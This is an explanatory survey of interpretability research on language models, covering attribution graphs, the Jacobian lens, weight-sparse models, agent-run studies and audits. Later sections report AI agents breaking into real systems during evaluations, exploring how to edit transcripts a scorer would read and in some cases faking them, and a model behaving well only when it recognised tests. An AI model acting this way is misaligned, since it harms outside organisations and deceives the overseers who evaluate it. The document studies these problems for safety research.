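A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. An attribution graph explains one of these runs and takes the text so far as given. Suppose a model writes "so 12 are left" while solving a word problem and gives the answer 24 a few lines later. The graph for "24" may lead back to "12", but explaining "12" takes another graph. Neither graph shows what would have happened if the model had picked a different word early on and solved the problem another way.

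Even a single graph is hard to build for a long text. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traces how Gemma 2 2B writes code, skips prompts of more than 550 characters. It keeps at most 8,192 features per graph, enough for about 80 tokens at 100 features per token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps only the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

Some researchers build several graphs and combine them. *GraphGhost* (2025) starts at the answer, finds the earlier tokens that contributed to it, builds a graph for each one that the model generated, and continues back to the question. When it merges the graphs, it records which connections exist but not how strong they are, so a decisive step looks the same as one that hardly mattered.

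*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each reasoning step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens, which keeps the graphs small but could miss a cause at an unselected token. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) leaves out everything a reasoning model shares with its base model, so its graphs show what the additional training changed but not how the model gets its answers overall.

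Others treat whole sentences as the causes. *Thought Anchors* (2025) lets a model continue its reasoning 100 times, with either the original sentence or one with a different meaning, and compares the final answers. The sentences that mattered most were usually those in which the model planned or went back to correct itself. This is a real intervention and accounts for the randomness of sampling. But a chain of 100 sentences requires 10,000 continuations, and the result doesn't explain what happens inside the model.

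To measure how one sentence affects a later one, *Thought Anchors* also blocks attention to the earlier sentence and checks how much the probabilities of the later tokens change. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits an equation for each step instead, roughly

log-probability of step j = constant + sum of w(i, j) over the earlier steps i that are present

By default, the method estimates the weights by leaving out one step at a time. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores predicted the models' behaviour better than other methods' scores did. But the equations have no interaction terms, and leaving out one step at a time misses redundant causes, such as a "12" that the model has written in two places. This is a serious limitation because reasoning models often repeat and check their own results.

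Measured causes also don't match the logic of the text very well. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) marked which steps build on which in QwQ-32B's written reasoning on competition maths problems, then tried to predict these links from the attention-blocking scores in *Thought Anchors*. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than always picking the nearest earlier steps. Perhaps the written argument isn't how the model gets its answer, but the scores may also mostly reflect the distance between steps. *ReasoningFlow* cites earlier work in which distance alone made such measurements noisy.

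Patching individual tokens can give unclear results too. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compared transformers trained with and without written reasoning. On comparison and sorting tasks, the models without written reasoning relied on a clear set of activations in the early layers to produce their answers. The models with it showed no clear link between particular tokens and the answer. But on a task that requires combining two facts, the model with written reasoning showed a clear chain from step to step. The difficulty therefore depends on the task as well as the length.

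Memory limits all of this work. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) generated reasoning chains of up to 16,384 tokens. For all but one of its models, it analysed at most four chains per question and left out any that exceeded the available memory.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) handles long conversations by averaging the activations over each message before extracting features. Each message then has about 128 active features regardless of length, so the graph grows with the number of messages rather than tokens. Averaging also brings out properties of the whole message. The researchers took the activations from Qwen2.5-7B as it read recorded chatbot conversations. In one of these, a chatbot had claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (it is 88). One of the averaged features active on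 this reply represented confidently stating false mathematical facts, while an ordinary autoencoder found only features about digits and numbers. The researchers picked this example by hand.

The averaged autoencoder loses detail. On the activations of single tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times the squared size of the activations, which is worse than outputting zeros. The error of an ordinary autoencoder was 0.16 times the squared size. The method may show which message led to a reply, but it can't show why the model produced a particular number in that reply.

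### Labour and compute

According to Anthropic, understanding a circuit takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually gets the overall picture in one to two hours, although checking it can take longer. At one hour per token, analyzing a 1,000-token answer would take 25 working weeks.

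Stronger pruning saves time but leaves more out. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt to four different sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting leaves 55 nodes to interpret and 30% of the important input unexplained. Reducing the unexplained share to 13% requires interpreting more than four times as many nodes.

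The transcoder also takes a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The model is 4.5 times the size, but training takes 18 times as long because the transcoder needs more features, more training text and larger vectors. *CLT-Forge* trained one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. A laboratory that trains large models can easily afford this, but it is a significant expense for a university group that wants to compare several models.

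Circuits made of neurons need no extra training, which has helped researchers study somewhat larger open models. *ADAG* (2026) traced circuits mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and repeated some of the analyses in Qwen3 32B. Tigges and colleagues studied neurons in a model with 35 billion parameters. These two larger models are about half the size of Chinchilla, but the explanations are much more detailed than a list of 45 components. Haiku may be larger, but Anthropic hasn't published its size, and the version studied dates from October 2024.

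Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers can explain may widen as models grow. The neuron counts from inneratom-ai fit this prediction. The number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest.

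## Ways of explaining large models despite these limits

If a model has too many connections to explain, researchers can train one with fewer, have AI agents do more of the analysis, or accept an explanation that covers less of the mechanism.

### Training models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took the first route in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron then has few enough connections for a person to follow.

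The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked when they replaced everything else with averages. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. In an early MLP layer, one neuron is active for any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, and removing the circuit makes the model fail.

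The model uses another circuit to decide whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far instead of counting them. As predicted from this mechanism, longer lists diluted the signal and caused mistakes.

A sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability, and the researchers struggled to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that they will become efficient enough for frontier models.

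An explanation of a sparse model also applies only to that model. Gao and colleagues tried to address this by training linear maps between the layers of an existing model and a sparse counterpart, so that changing a unit in the sparse model produces a corresponding change in the existing one. Their results are preliminary, and the sparse counterpart, like a replacement model, may compute the answer differently from the existing model.

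### Letting agents run the experiments

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which AI agents carry out a whole study. One agent proposes hypotheses, drawing on a database of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms. Another turns a hypothesis into an experiment using a library of 32 standard methods. A verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from completed experiments, and repeats supported findings with other methods, datasets or models. After a separate review by GPT-5.4, a fourth agent decides what to revise.

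In one study, Mechanist looked at how models handle other people's false beliefs. For example, a model may know that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey. The prompt says that James believes it is in Los Angeles, then asks either where the final is or what James believes. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, Mechanist ranked the attention heads by importance for each question and set the top ones to zero.

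| Pythia-1B | Says what James believes | Gives the true location |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 86% | 78% |
| "Attributed belief" head set to 0 | 34% | 71% |
| "Personal belief" heads set to 0 | 100% | 21% |
| A model that always repeats James's belief | 100% | 0% |

The first three rows are Mechanist's results. Turning off the "attributed belief" head hardly changed the model's predictions on ordinary text, so the drop to 34% doesn't come from general damage to the model.

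However, the ablations don't fully support the names given to the heads. Without the "personal belief" heads, the model behaves much like the one in the last row. Those heads may only stop it from copying a place the prompt has just mentioned, whether or not the place is part of someone's belief. One could test this by mentioning Los Angeles as, say, the city where James lives, and then asking where the final is.

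Wang, Fang and colleagues measured Mechanist's reliability by having it reproduce 16 published papers. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 judged the results, and Mechanist did better than Claude Code and an earlier AI-scientist system. This is a useful check on whether the agents run experiments properly, but a weaker one on new discoveries, because there is no published answer to compare them with.

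The agents revise a hypothesis or an experiment until the conclusion passes or the budget runs out, and with enough revision, some false findings will eventually pass any fixed test. Repeating a finding on another model helps, as long as the agents didn't use that model while revising. All four agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in these studies, so they may share blind spots, which is presumably why a different company's model does the review.

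Some of Mechanist's findings describe a model's behaviour rather than its mechanism. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, kept only the teacher's safe answers, and trained a second copy of the original model, the "student", on those. The student gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions with text and images, compared with 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. The comparison shows that something in the safe-looking answers made the student less safe, but it doesn't show which parts of the student changed.

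Agents reduce one obstacle, the human time required, but they still face the others. For example, an agent tracing a graph full of error nodes will get stuck where a person would. The belief study used Pythia and OLMo, a similar family of models, because their developers released copies saved throughout training.

### Reading concepts with the Jacobian lens

A large model can be explained more coarsely by identifying the concepts it is using at some point, without tracing every step between them. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, does this by turning the residual stream at a middle layer into a ranked list of words. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the method. The title refers to a neuroscience theory in which the brain places a few items at a time in a shared workspace.

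A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it contains the change in each coordinate of the final residual stream for a small change in each coordinate at layer L. The researchers compute

J_L = average of (slopes of the final stream at position t′ with respect to the stream at layer L and position t)

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. They then read an activation h at layer L with

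word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_L · h))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final stream into logits, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. In effect, the lens replaces all the layers after L with a single matrix.

The J-lens averages a direction's effect over many contexts to separate a general disposition to say a word from what happens in one context. Suppose a direction raises the logit of "Rugby" by 2 in half of all contexts and does nothing in the rest. Its average effect is 1, so "Rugby" appears in the readout. If the direction instead lowers the logit by 2 in the other half, its average effect is 0 and the lens misses it, even though it may determine the answer in every context. The J-lens therefore works badly for concepts whose effect depends on what else is active.

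An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final predictions. The workspace paper calls this objective correlational and finds that the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer instead of showing the steps before it. The J-lens does show some of these steps. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens readout contained "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

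### Whether the concepts drive the output

Such a readout shows that the activation contains directions that promote "nine" and "seven" on average. To find out whether a concept matters on a given prompt, the researchers swap it for another. They measure how much of two words' lens vectors an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. If an activation contains 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby", it contains 1 unit of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby" after the swap.

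When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". After they swapped in "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the swapped-in word reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials, even though the researchers used only words that were outside the top ten before the swap.

They also tested whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. They obtained a vector for each concept from the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and split it into a part made of up to 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. When both parts were scaled to the same size, swapping the lens part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder succeeded in 5%.

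This gap arises partly because the researchers selected the lens vectors for their effect on the model's output, so the remainder should have less effect. When they also held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values at every layer, the remainder's small effect on the swaps vanished. They conclude that this effect had passed through the lens vectors. But in the last layers, a word's lens vector is almost the direction used to compute that word's logit. Holding its coordinate fixed there would keep the word from becoming more likely, whichever route the concept had taken.

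An experiment with delayed effects is more convincing. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. In most trials, the model named the concept they had added. When they added the "lightning" vector while the model read the question, it mentioned lightning only when it reached the point in its answer where it named the thought. A vector that merely pushed the model to say "lightning" should have had an effect earlier too.

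The evidence also covers behaviour other than naming things. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, which the training had not covered directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the readout of those conversations, and ablating the corresponding directions removed most of the improvement.

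A concept's absence from the readout is much weaker evidence than its presence. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it chose one, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked for the part of speech. The model must have been using grammatical information both times. So someone checking a model for hidden intentions can't rule them out just because the lens shows no sign of them.

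The lens also covers only single-token concepts, gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. It doesn't show what caused a concept to appear or how two concepts combined, which an attribution graph is meant to show.

Outside reactions were fairly positive. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* agrees that the method finds something significant, but warns against reading too much into explanations that researchers fit to results afterwards. In a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues on the paper, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model.

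The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in October 2026, deals with the noisy positions that corrupt the J-lens average. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also computes the slopes more cleanly and filters out spurious words. It is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens.

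Ayonrinde and Lindsey report, as an early result, that the weighted lens reveals the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens does. One drawback is that the weights make the lens depend partly on what counted as a good readout during fitting, a choice the original average did not involve. Repeating the swap experiments with both lenses would show whether the weighted lens is also better at identifying what causes the model's output.

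### Descriptions in whole sentences

Natural language autoencoders give up even more precision to produce readable output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description.

This training does not directly reward true descriptions. The two copies could converge on wording that helps the reconstruction but misleads a human reader. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to a description, and that the describing model may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

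For this reason, the best evidence comes from cases with a known answer. In one benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents given these descriptions did better than agents without them, and sometimes succeeded even without the data that had made the model misaligned. The descriptions are therefore a good source of hypotheses to test.

### Investigating what a model did

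In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked into how to edit those transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful fakes, all of them small.

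METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI says its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched the reports by METR and OpenAI and found no mention of activations or interpretability. The reports describe in detail what the agents did, but rely on the agents' own words to explain why.

Anthropic faced a similar question in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during evaluations. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The question is whether Claude believed the targets were simulated, which would be a very different failure from attacking systems it recognised as real. A transcript can show this only to the extent that the model wrote down the basis for its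 actions.

Searching transcripts is still the only practical way to find such incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million of them for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. Nobody could build attribution graphs for that many transcripts, so researchers use internal methods afterwards, on the few cases that need explaining.

In a further case, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists this assessment and the one on the four earlier incidents among the investigations that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested heavily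 in.

An earlier audit shows more concretely how internal evidence can establish why a model behaved as it did. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model could have become well behaved, or it could have recognised the tests and behaved well because of that.

To separate the two, Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the tests. With this steering, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Google DeepMind describes this as a broken test that interpretability researchers repaired.

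The result supports the second explanation, because weakening the signal for "this is a test" changed the behaviour in the expected direction. But steering can also make a model behave worse just by disturbing it, which Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty of such work. To control for this, researchers can subtract other vectors of the same size and check whether misbehaviour rises as much. The 8% rate is also not a good estimate for ordinary use, because the steering removed only part of the model's awareness that it was being tested.

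Researchers have found the same thing with later tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model represented being in an evaluation without saying so. They confirmed these cases with independent methods. In the workspace paper, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens during some tests, and ablating them could bring out hidden harmful behaviour.

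### The turn to measurable problems

The vector that worked on Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cites this case to explain why it gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In December 2025 it announced that it would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge methods by their results on tasks with a clear measure of success.

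The team argues that complete explanations still look far off, citing superposition, the errors of learned features, self-repair, and the growing role of sampling and tool use in what models do. It also argues that researchers easily fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, without knowing what any given reconstruction error meant for understanding the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of that year.

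The team learned more by applying the autoencoders to tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle new kinds of data better than an ordinary linear probe, but this was mostly false. Results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor. Nanda reports that autoencoders did worse than linear probes and steering vectors at detecting or changing a known concept. They did well at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, such as features that indicate whether a model has any information about a person.

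These comparisons are a fair reason not to use an autoencoder as a detector. They are weaker evidence about causal explanation, because a probe can outperform an autoencoder at detection by reading information that the network never uses. A probe also needs labelled examples, so someone must already suspect the concept is present. In keeping with this, the team advises starting with the simplest methods and using complicated ones when those fail.

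Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of networks through their parts, and now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at doing so than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A second reason is the demand for investigations like those above. The team still does basic research, but much of it now describes models at a coarser level than individual features.

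In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argues that demanding a payoff within ten years steers people away from discoveries like Newton's or Darwin's, which nobody could have planned around their expected uses. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if methods have to beat simple baselines to survive, the field will keep whichever ones score well, whether or not they produce understanding.

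Google DeepMind argues that tasks can measure how well researchers understand a model. For example, researchers can train a model to have a secret goal and test whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. The team also concedes that any such task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only open admissions of lying would do very well on a poorly designed benchmark but fail on a model that deceives strategically.

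### Goodfire's case for continuing

Cammarata at Goodfire draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same years of research. Cammarata argues that researchers turned to learned features because neurons seemed too tangled to interpret, but Goodfire's neuron studies suggest that most are not. The disappointing results would then reflect problems with the second model used to learn those features, not with explaining the network itself. If neurons are legible, AI agents could test explanations of circuits at a scale that people never could. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and promises details in a companion paper.

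According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. testingthewaters considers the neuron studies well thought out but notes that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the techniques work on those labs' unpublished architectures.

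If Cammarata is right, one of Google DeepMind's reasons becomes much weaker, because explaining a model through its neurons leaves no reconstruction error. Self-repair and the difficulty of explaining long outputs would remain. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and the essay's main evidence is about what neurons respond to, not whether anyone can explain a large model's whole decision.

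The two sides could settle some of their disagreement with a harder version of the earlier audit, in which neurons helped to find hidden behaviours. One group would get the neurons, another would get probes and steering vectors, and a third would get only the transcripts. Each group would then predict what the model will do after a change that none of them has tried.
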